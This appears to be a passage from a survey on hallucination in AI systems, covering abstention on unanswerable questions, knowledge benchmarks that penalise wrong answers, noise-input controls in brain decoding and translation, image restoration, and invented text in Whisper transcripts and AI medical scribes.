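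When the models abstained, they could usually explain why, so their refusals were evidently not random. On SUM, Qwen3-14B gave a correct reason for abstaining in 48.2% of the unanswerable cases, or almost nine tenths of its abstentions.

Models that failed to abstain sometimes kept reconsidering the problem until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, a behavior Liu and colleagues call "cognitive fixation". In other cases, they invented missing information. When asked how much a shopper would save by buying an appliance through a television advertisement, one model added a $9.99 shipping and handling charge that was not in the problem and calculated a saving of 6.

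The charge is plausible because advertisements like this often add one, but the model may also have memorized it. SUM draws on competitions whose original problems have been public for years, so a model may have learned the number that somebody later deleted. Researchers could test this by comparing invented numbers with the deleted ones. A close match would show that the content comes from particular training examples rather than general patterns in such problems.

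Missing information also affected how much the models wrote. R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 1,829 tokens on UMWP's unanswerable problems and 613 on the answerable ones, so it processes incomplete problems somewhat differently from complete ones, even when it answers them. Liu and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs that they recognized when a problem was unanswerable.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

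A model asked about an unfamiliar name can fail by inventing facts or by denying too much. The researcher Martin Monperrus asked various models about himself during 2025 and early 2026. GPT-5.1 gave two false statements, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave none. Qwen3-235B returned a statement that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as true but points out that the model gave no biography. A test of one person is only an anecdote, but it shows that counting false statements can miss a failure to provide information.

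Larger tests count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. For example, in the SimpleQA comparison of two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini differed in accuracy by only two percentage points, but o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. Kalai and colleagues first published this comparison in September 2025, with somewhat different figures.

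*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. A model's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores zero. In the first results, published in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

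The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which it calculates in an unusual way, dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put this rate at 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model took first place because it answered more questions correctly, not because it had become more likely to abstain when it could not.

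Scores rose quickly during 2026. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first in the spring, with a net score of 33. GPT-5.5 was more accurate, at 57%, but scored only 20. By about September, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

In October, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

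Claude Fable 5.1 had a published accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that its accuracy was about 59% and that it answered about 5% of all questions wrongly.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
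| SimpleQA, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| AA-Omniscience v1, spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| AA-Omniscience v1, about September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The percentages are rounded, and for AA-Omniscience "neither" includes partial answers as well as abstentions.

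Which of the two leading models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, so it would win if there were no penalty. With a penalty of one point, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by eight points. With a penalty of three points, which suits users who want an answer only when the model is at least 75% confident, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2, assuming neither model would behave differently if told about the larger penalty.

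A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the September leaderboard, at 1%. A model that small can't store many facts, so it must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly, and perhaps some it could. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

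A newer model can abstain less often than its predecessor. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. In effect, it had become more willing to answer without getting better at telling which questions it could answer.

Mythos Preview, an earlier model in that line, was very cautious on hard questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's evaluation of the model, reports its results on questions in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. The model was unsure about 55.2% of the questions and wrong about 12.1%. If it answered the rest correctly, it was right about 73% of the time when it committed to an answer. The guide calls this well calibrated, but showing that would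 require comparing the model's accuracy with its confidence at each confidence level.

Kalai and colleagues wanted prominent leaderboards to penalise guessing, and this has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience in its main index of model intelligence, although it gives accuracy twice the weight.

However, all the questions in these knowledge tests have answers. The tests measure whether a model recognises gaps in what it has learned, and a model that is good at this could still invent a shipping charge. A model could also score well while abstaining on many questions it would have answered correctly, because the net score does not separate these abstentions from sensible ones.

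### Prompts with no content

Chat software adds markers to show a model where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, with nothing after it. Because language models continue whatever text they receive, the model wrote a plausible user request and then an end marker. Xu and colleagues then passed the request back to the model as an ordinary prompt, and it wrote a reply.

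They repeated this with the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions until they had 4 million requests with replies. More than half of the larger model's requests sought information. Creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics came next. Another model flagged less than 1% of the material as potentially harmful. The text was realistic enough to train on. A basic version of Llama-3-8B that learned from it performed about as well on some tasks as Meta's official chat version, which had learned from more than 10 million examples.

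This is the closest any experiment with a chat model comes to sampling its prior directly. Every run starts from the same input, so all the variety in the outputs comes from the random choice of tokens, whereas the variety in Whisper's transcripts of non-speech audio came from the recordings.

The results also show that a model's prior depends on context. Like the wording of a question about a missing X-ray, the opening marker is evidence about what comes next, and it makes a request far more probable than an encyclopedia paragraph. Xu and colleagues shifted the distribution further with system prompts. The model wrote mathematical requests when the prompt described a mathematics assistant, and requests in Chinese when it described an assistant for Chinese speakers. Models that specialise in code or mathematics wrote requests in their own fields without such a prompt.

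These requests are not hallucinations in the usual sense, because the model makes no claim about a real user and there is no correct answer. Ending the turn without writing anything would not have been better either. User turns in the training data almost always contain text, so the model has little reason to give the end marker a high probability at the first step. By contrast, when a real user sends an empty message, the turn has already closed and the model has to reply, so it can sensibly ask what the person wants.

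It is less clear how chat models learn to write requests. Developers often train them only on the replies and exclude the users' messages from the loss, so this training never directly rewards a model for predicting a request. Xu and colleagues found that their method works even on models trained this way. They hypothesise that the models retain an implicit memory of the requests in their training data, but leave this for future research. Another possible source is pretraining, since web text contains many questions people have asked each other.

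## Noise-input tests in translation, brain decoding and image restoration

A system can ignore its input and still produce plausible output. To check for this, researchers replace the input with noise and see whether the output scores worse. If the score stays the same, the output came from the prior. Asking a visual question without the image is a version of the same test. The test matters most in brain decoding, because nobody can tell by looking at a brain recording whether it contains the information being decoded.

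A fall in the score is harder to interpret, because the system may have been using the input, or the noise may have been so unlike its training data that the network failed. A fairer control pairs real recordings with the wrong labels. *Brain-to-text*, which describes a speech decoder for implanted electrodes, used this control to measure how well the language model and dictionary did without neural information. It shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place. The signals still looked like brain activity and each label was as common as before, but the labels no longer matched the signals.

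### Sentences from brain waves

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a well-known design for turning EEG into sentences. An encoder converts the EEG recorded as a person reads each word into vectors, and a pretrained language model such as BART writes the sentence from them. The recordings came from ZuCo, a dataset collected while people read film reviews and Wikipedia articles.

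Jo and colleagues trained each model once on EEG and once on random numbers, and tested both versions on both kinds of input. The table shows BART's BLEU-1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Given the correct previous words | Given its own previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
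| noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| noise | noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The version that never received a brain recording, in training or testing, scored highest in both columns.

The third column shows how earlier studies had hidden the problem. They used teacher forcing, in which the software gives the decoder the correct previous words at every step. If somebody reads "the president of the United States", a language model that receives "the president of the United" will probably write "States" without any help from the EEG. If it writes something else, the software corrects the mistake before the next word. Teacher forcing is a normal way to train a model, but it wouldn't work for a person who can't speak, because the software wouldn't have the correct words to give the decoder.

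Without this help, the outputs often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. For a sentence from a film review, the version trained and tested on EEG produced a statement that somebody was elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946. The version trained and tested on noise produced text about somebody's education at the University of Virginia. The invented content closely follows the training text, since biographies are common in ZuCo.

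Without teacher forcing, one model, T5, dropped from 16.64 to 15.42 when noise replaced the EEG. But it scored 15.54 when both trained and tested on noise, so the EEG added very little even for T5.

Jo and colleagues concluded that studies should include a noise baseline, avoid teacher forcing in evaluation and report their methods openly. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists stricter rules that the same team proposed later. Under these rules, the noise should have the same dimensions as the EEG, and a model should beat the noise baseline by a statistically significant margin before researchers claim it has learned from brain signals.

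Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models and again found no statistically distinguishable difference between EEG and noise on ZuCo. They attribute this to the data, because a person's EEG for one sentence changes from day to day and ZuCo has no repeated readings from which a model could learn what stays the same. They recorded two people silently recalling sentences over eight days, with some sentences repeated 16 times. They then measured the correlation between a vector computed from the EEG and a vector for the sentence, instead of comparing texts. All eight models did better on EEG than on noise, and the best reached 0.17 on EEG and 0.065 on noise. Without the repetitions, the advantage almost disappeared.

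This is reasonable evidence that EEG carries some information about a sentence, but not yet evidence of a working decoder, because the same model's text scored hardly better on EEG (BLEU-1 of 16.23) than on noise (16.04). The correlation also rose as more of the test sentences appeared in the training data, while adding other sentences didn't help, so the models may mostly have learned to recognise familiar sentences.

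SemKey, a system that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, passes the noise test without teacher forcing. It predicts a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from the EEG, then has a language model write the sentence from those predictions and the EEG vectors. Its output contained 2.71% of the correct sentences' content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) on real EEG and 0.04% on noise. However, an older model that wrote the same sentence for every input scored 2.04%, so SemKey recovers few of the actual words.

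SemKey does better at conveying the gist. A program matched its output to the right sentence among 24 in 16.2% of cases, compared with 4.2% by chance. A system that could only tell film reviews from biographies, and otherwise guessed, would succeed about 8% of the time. SemKey's output therefore conveys more than the topic, but some of that information may not come from the brain recordings. Its encoder also receives labels for the reader and the version of ZuCo. In the recordings that Jo and colleagues list, only the first version contains film reviews, so the version label could help reveal the topic.

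When given noise, SemKey produces gibberish, whereas GLIM, an earlier system that also works without teacher forcing, still produces fluent sentences. Gibberish is safer because a reader can see that something has gone wrong, but SemKey is still producing text instead of abstaining. Random numbers are also an easy test because they look nothing like EEG, and a recording of somebody who isn't thinking of any sentence would be a harder one.

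### Pictures from brain scans

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and several systems use it to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. A translator, often a linear regression, converts the scan into vectors that an image generator accepts, and the generator produces an image from them. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two such systems, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and one called Brain-Diffuser. Both had produced impressive images on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains scans of people viewing photographs.

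Shirakawa and colleagues removed the information from brain data by shuffling each voxel's values across the test pictures. They then followed Takagi and Nishimoto's published procedure of generating five images for each picture and keeping the one most similar to it. Some results were convincing, but they were selected examples, so they show that the procedure can produce a good match from uninformative data, not how often it does. Choosing the best image also adds information, because it requires comparing the images with the original picture.

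The dataset made lucky matches easier. Its pictures fell into only about 40 groups, each of which a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe, and the same groups appeared in training and testing. A linear translator makes this worse. Its prediction is always a weighted sum of the vectors y₁, y₂, … from training:

prediction = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The scan determines only the weights m. If the training vectors form a few tight clusters, the predictions tend to stay near those clusters, which Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. When they removed one group from training and tested on it, the translator often failed to identify that group even once. On a second dataset, whose training and test categories differed, both systems produced realistic but largely wrong pictures, even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape. An older method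 from Shirakawa and colleagues' laboratory produced less realistic but more faithful images on both datasets.

They recommend testing on kinds of pictures absent from training, including artificial shapes. They also propose a recovery check, which gives the generator a picture's true vectors to see whether it can redraw the picture. Both systems drew the right subject with the wrong appearance, so even a perfect reading of the brain would not have recovered the picture.

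Finally, they warn against relying on pairwise identification, which asks whether a reconstruction is closer to the right picture than to another one. Suppose the test pictures fall into k equally large categories. If a system can't distinguish pictures within a category but picks the right one from different categories with probability q, its accuracy is

(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

With two categories and perfect sorting between them, this is already 75%.

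Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the same concern in the Bayesian terms used earlier for speech. Evidence for a claim is strong only if it would be unlikely if the claim were false. In their illustrative example, a faithful reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%, so realism multiplies the odds of faithfulness by only 1.06. If viewers can pick the right picture from 100 candidates 90% of the time with a faithful reconstruction, but only 1% of the time with a spurious one, a correct pick multiplies the odds by 90. They add that a control has to repeat the whole procedure, including any selection of the best image. A control that removed the brain signal but skipped the selection would miss the problem with the five images.

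Newer tests with a better control are more favourable to some systems. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) compiles results from experiments in which 500 people had to choose which of two reconstructions matched a picture or a word. The wrong option came from the same system but a different brain pattern, so both options benefited equally from the generator's prior. Brain-Diffuser scored 80% for pictures people had seen and 74% for pictures they had only imagined. A 2025 system called MIRAGE (unrelated to the mirages of image models) scored 84% and 78%. Takagi and Nishimoto's system was at chance on both.

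Brain-Diffuser's images therefore depend on the brain signal, but this doesn't refute the criticism that they mostly convey the category. The test used only six simple shapes and six scenes, plus six concept words in the imagined part, so a rough idea of the subject could often be enough to do well. Zhang, Liang and Zhou propose a stricter version that replaces the brain activity with activity recorded for another picture of the same category. If the score stays the same, the system has recovered only the category and the generator has supplied the rest.

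Imagined pictures are also a useful test because they produce a weaker brain signal than seen ones. MindEye2 scored 83% for seen pictures but only 57% for imagined ones. *NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland et al., 2025) found that simple linear decoders generally carry over better to imagined pictures, while complex decoders tend to overfit the data from seen pictures.

### Translations detached from the source

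Machine translation has a similar failure, called a detached hallucination, in which the output is fluent but unrelated to the source sentence. In a related failure, called an oscillatory hallucination, the translation repeats a phrase over and over.

In 2018, Katherine Lee and colleagues introduced a test that changes the input slightly instead of removing it. They translated a sentence, then translated it again after a small change, such as inserting a stray token. They counted a hallucination when a decent translation became an unrelated one. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applies this rule by requiring a BLEU score of at least 20 for the original translation and at most 3 for the disturbed one. In that experiment, the stray token went at the start of the translation. Although the source sentence was intact, the model largely ignored it.

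These inputs still contain nearly all of the source, so they are not really low-evidence. They show that a decoder can fall back on its prior even when it has the evidence it needs. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trace some of this behavior to specific patterns of noise in the training corpus, which they found could produce both detached and oscillatory translations. A translation model can learn bad pairings from its corpus, much as Whisper may have learned to associate silence with subtitle credits.

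It is unclear how often the language models people now use for translation invent content when the source is nonsense. A chat model can reply that the text has no meaning, a response that models do not learn from ordinary translation data.

### Detail that the measurement leaves open

Software that sharpens a blurred photograph has to add detail that the photograph doesn't contain. Suppose a camera averages each pair of neighbouring pixels and records 50 for one pair. The original pixels could have been 50 and 50, 20 and 80, or 100 and 0. All of these fit the measurement, so the software chooses among them using what it has learned about typical images.

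*PULSE* (2020) describes a method for enlarging photographs of faces by searching a face generator's outputs for a sharp face that matches the low-resolution original when shrunk. Enlarging a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024 means replacing each pixel with 4,096 new ones, so many different faces match the same original. In June 2020, users found that the method turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man. The most likely reason is that the generator was trained mostly on white faces, though the search method may have contributed.

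Choosing the most probable face can also exaggerate an imbalance in the training data. If 80% of the sharp faces that fit a blurred picture are white, a system that always picks the most probable kind will produce a white face every time, just as the imaginary recogniser always wrote "thank you".

In medicine, the same mechanism can hide a disease. Taking fewer measurements shortens an MRI scan, but software must then fill in what the scanner didn't measure. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) warns that even a large training set may lack rare abnormalities, in which case the prior favours healthy tissue. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces an example from earlier research in which a reconstruction removed the signs of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. In another example, the software added a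 fold to the image of a brain.

Such errors are hard to notice. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes artefacts that a viewer can often spot from plausible details that only a comparison with the true image reveals. Common quality scores measure realism, similarity or agreement with the measurement, but don't directly check whether a particular detail is real. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) presents a method that compares small patches of the restored image and a reference to find where their fine structure differs. This works for testing software, but a patient's scan normally has no reference to compare with.

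Making images more realistic can increase the risk. In the two-pixel example, say the originals were either 100 and 0 or 0 and 100, with equal probability. A grey answer of 50 and 50 is always off by 50 per pixel, for an average squared error of 2,500. A sharp answer looks more like a real photograph, but its average squared error is 5,000, because it is exactly right half the time and off by 100 per pixel the other half. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) cites a general proof that realism and accuracy conflict in this way.

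A speech recogniser should write nothing for silence, but a restoration program has to fill in some uncertain details to be useful, so viewers need to be able to tell which details it inferred. One way to mark them is to generate many reconstructions that fit the same measurement and highlight where they differ. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* warns that this can present an invented feature as certain if the distribution of generated images differs from the real one. The method can also fail when the prior is too narrow. For example, if the generator produces only white faces, the reconstructions won't differ in skin colour, so the program won't mark it as a guess.

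## What transcription systems in use have written over silence

Silence in everyday recordings is mostly pauses between stretches of speech. If a recogniser produces text for a pause, that text appears in the transcript among sentences that someone actually said.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in interviews. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and people who have it tend to speak slowly, with longer pauses. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English speech into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service.

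### Invented sentences in interviews

The researchers transcribed every clip twice, in April and May 2023, because they expected real words to stay much the same between runs and invented ones to change. After the words "pick the bread and peanut butter", for example, one run added a step about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added a step about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the human transcript, then checked those clips by hand.

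The check confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Over both runs, 312 of about 26,000 transcripts contained invented text, a rate of about 1.2% per run. The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses any invention that is identical in both runs, and stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching" are especially likely to repeat.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful, some in more than one way. Violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes appeared in 19%, and made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%. Eight percent contained what they call false authority, such as web links or a presenter's thanks to viewers. When one speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller" to the transcript.

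Whisper invented text for 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that pauses explain the difference, since stretches without a detectable voice took up 41% of the average clip in the aphasia group and 15% in the control group. But within each group, pauses made little difference. Among speakers with aphasia, they took up 42.4% of the clips with invented text and 40.6% of the others. In the researchers' statistical model, raising the share of pauses from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.3, while ten extra spoken words multiply them by about 1.75. Pauses therefore probably explain only part of the gap between the groups. The share of pauses is also a crude measure, because it doesn't distinguish one long pause from several short ones.

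Whisper had improved by December 2023, when it invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips. Chance can't explain the drop, because the counts imply that Whisper had failed on 125 of the clips in both earlier runs, and an unchanged system would have failed on far more than 12. Koenecke and colleagues credit updates that OpenAI made in late November. Nine of the 12 clips that still failed were recordings of speakers with aphasia.

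"Careless Whisper" reports that services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable invented text on the 187 clips, and concludes that the problem is specific to OpenAI. That conclusion goes too far, because the clips were chosen for Whisper's failures. A fair comparison would search all 13,140 clips for text invented by each service. The result does show that other systems can transcribe these clips without inventing such text.

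### From short clips to whole recordings

Some people who use Whisper report much higher rates. Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers for an Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. (Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.) One researcher had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer had found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

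These reports are compatible with a rate of about 1% because they count transcripts rather than short clips. An hour of audio contains 360 ten-second stretches. If Whisper invents text for 1.2% of them, an hour-long transcript contains about four invented passages on average. If these occur independently, only about one such transcript in 75 has none.

Short clips can also hide the failure, because researchers usually cut them to the parts where somebody is speaking. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on clips from seven collections and flagged output that repeated the same token at least six times in a row or contained words where a speech detector found no speech.

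| Collection | Recordings | Clips flagged per 8,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 4,376 | 54.70% |
| AMI | meetings, with distant microphones | 235 | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 33 | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | conference calls | 31 | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | clean audio with unreliable transcripts | 9 | 0.11% |
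| VoxPopuli | parliamentary speeches | 4 | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, "clean" part | carefully selected read speech | 1 | 0.01% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both draw on YouTube, yet their rates differ by a factor of more than 130. Zolkepli attributes the difference to how the audio was cut. Keeping only the stretches that match a transcript removes the long gaps, the music and the closing credits. A recogniser tested on what remains has few opportunities to write over silence, so the test understates how often it will do so on full recordings.

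Cutting may not explain the whole difference, because many AudioSet clips contain sounds but no speech. Running Whisper on the original GigaSpeech recordings before and after cutting would test this directly. Zolkepli's rule also misses an invented sentence in a clip that contains real speech, unless the sentence loops. It would not have flagged the egg wash, for example, so the low rates in the table don't count every hallucination.

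### Medical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes. They usually transcribe the conversation first and then use a language model to write the note, so either step can add something nobody said.

Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based transcription tool from the company Nabla, although OpenAI warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. It erased the audio afterwards, so nobody could compare those transcripts with what people had said.

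In reply, two Nabla employees, Raison and Humeau, reported in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla’s speech-to-text engine* that the company's own model invented nothing for the 187 AphasiaBank clips. That is good evidence that retraining removed those failures, but the clips can't reveal new ones. In a separate post, *How Nabla uses Whisper*, they explained that Nabla had trained the model on 7,000 hours of medical audio. The product also splits each draft note into facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and other information about the patient. This check can catch a fact that the note-writing step added, but it is much less likely to catch a sentence that the recogniser invented, because that sentence is already in the transcript.

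Nabla also said that, over 9 million appointments, users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue. But without a recording, doctors have to rely on their memory of the appointment to notice invented text. Nabla stores the audio only if the clinician chooses to keep it, the employer's policy allows it and the patient consents.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribes. Each vendor received recordings of the same two simulated appointments. Nine of the 20 products made things up, including a referral for therapy and a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, which is more likely to be mishearing than invention. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's possible score and a presence in Ontario for 30%. There was no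 minimum score for accuracy, so a product could score zero on it and still be approved. The vendors generated the notes themselves, out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, gave 142 recorded or scripted consultations to three commercial scribes. In one, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note had "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, in its place. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

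Some of these inventions can't come from the speech recogniser. One of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio, yet several of its notes described a patient as female when the consultation never stated the patient's sex. The other two sometimes described physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. Medical notes normally have a section for examination findings, and an empty section may prompt a model to invent some, much as a question about "this chest X-ray" does.

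Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes, a figure that also includes omissions and misheard details. AI models counted the errors, and two clinicians upheld nearly all of those in the samples they checked. The rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Given the same sample of suspected errors, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often a scribe marked something as unknown, so their data don't give a hallucination rate for inaudible answers.

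*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use in England by August 2026 and that none was regulated as a medical device. This is surprising because the Auditor General of Ontario cites April 2025 guidance that the English health service should use only scribes registered as medical devices.

### Where the subtitle credits come from

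The phrases that Whisper writes over silence are clues to their origin. Besides the Arabic translator's name and the German broadcaster's credit, Zolkepli lists the Russian for "to be continued", and Healy relays a Romanian request to like and subscribe. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes similar requests in transcripts of a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast that never mentioned social media.

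The phrases strongly suggest that Whisper learned from online video. Koenecke and colleagues add that OpenAI reportedly used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. This is weaker evidence because it concerns GPT-4's training, not Whisper's.

One explanation is that Whisper falls back on frequent text. A single translator's name may seem too rare for that, but what matters is how often a whole transcript recurs. People rarely say exactly the same thing twice, whereas a credit is the same every time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 Arabic training windows contain only one translator's credit and the other 980 each contain a different sentence. The credit is then by far the most common transcript, although 98% of the windows contain something else. (Because Whisper writes one token at a time, the credit's first word would also have to be a common way to begin.)

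The rival explanation is the one Healy endorses, that subtitlers' credits acted as wrong labels for silence and music, and Whisper learned the link.

Both accounts predict that the phrases will differ by language, but they predict different triggers. If Whisper is falling back on frequent text, any uninformative audio should trigger the phrases, including a babble of unintelligible voices. If it has learned to associate credits with silence, music and applause, credits should be much more common over those sounds than over babble.

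The reports weakly support a learned link between silence and credits. Users say that complete silence always produces the translator's name in Arabic, as might happen if training had paired the two, but they didn't try babble for comparison. Whisper also pads every short clip with silence, yet Zolkepli measured a word error rate of only 3.5% for large-v3 on LibriSpeech, a collection of mostly short clips of read speech. If the added silence regularly produced credits, the error rate would be much higher, so any learned link must apply mainly to windows that contain no speech.

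When a window does contain speech, the invented text often continues what the speaker was saying, as with the recipe. In these cases, the model seems more likely to be falling back on text that is probable given the words so far. Both explanations may be right, for different inputs.

Researchers could settle the matter by training two small recognisers on the same transcripts. The first would learn the credits from silent endings, as Whisper may have done. The second would learn them from recordings of people reading the credits aloud, with no silent clips in its training data. If both wrote credits over silence, the frequency of the credits in the transcripts would be enough to explain the error. If only the first did, the explanation would also need the pairing of credits with silence in training.

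### Missing recordings, unknown totals and changing software

Reports from everyday use rarely include the audio. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Without a recording, no one can tell whether the software misheard a word, filled a pause or added the claim while writing the letter.

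The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how common a problem is. Users are more likely to post about a stranger's name than about a stray "so", and nobody posts about a silence that correctly produced no text. The phrases vary between reports. For German, one user got the broadcaster's credit and another got "Vielen Dank" ("thank you very much").

OpenAI reported that a transcription model released in December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence, and about 70% fewer than its previous GPT-4o-transcribe models. These figures imply that the previous models had already cut hallucinations to about a third of Whisper's level. OpenAI gave no underlying rates, so how often the new model still hallucinates is unknown. OpenAI's July guide, *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026),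 offers Whisper's users two newer replacements, but companies that run their own copies of Whisper may keep using it for years.

The models that invent less text may also miss more speech. In *Gpt-4o-mini-transcribe and gpt-4o-transcribe not as good as whisper*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person reports that the newer models don't try to transcribe background noise, while others report missing words, especially at the start and end of short messages. OpenAI reports lower word error rates for the December model on two standard benchmarks, Common Voice and FLEURS, which is evidence against widespread deletion. But both benchmarks consist of people reading single sentences aloud, so they contain few of the hesitations and long pauses of ordinary conversation.

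## What measurements inside models show

A model that describes a missing X-ray may have failed to detect that the X-ray is missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers try to tell them apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

### Reading, removing and changing activations

In a transformer, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. This vector has 1,280 numbers in Whisper large-v3, but suppose it had only two and a recording produced (3, 4).

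A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results, so weights of 1 and 0 give a score of 3. If speech nearly always scores above 2 and noise below it, the vector carries information about whether somebody is speaking. But a probe only reads the vector, so it can't show that later layers use the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may detect something else that tends to accompany speech, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

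Ablation removes a part of the network, often by setting its output to zero. If the invented text disappears, that part was necessary for producing it. The part may not be the source of the text, though, because removing it can disrupt every other part that depends on it. A related method, patching, replaces a part's output with the output it gave for a different input.

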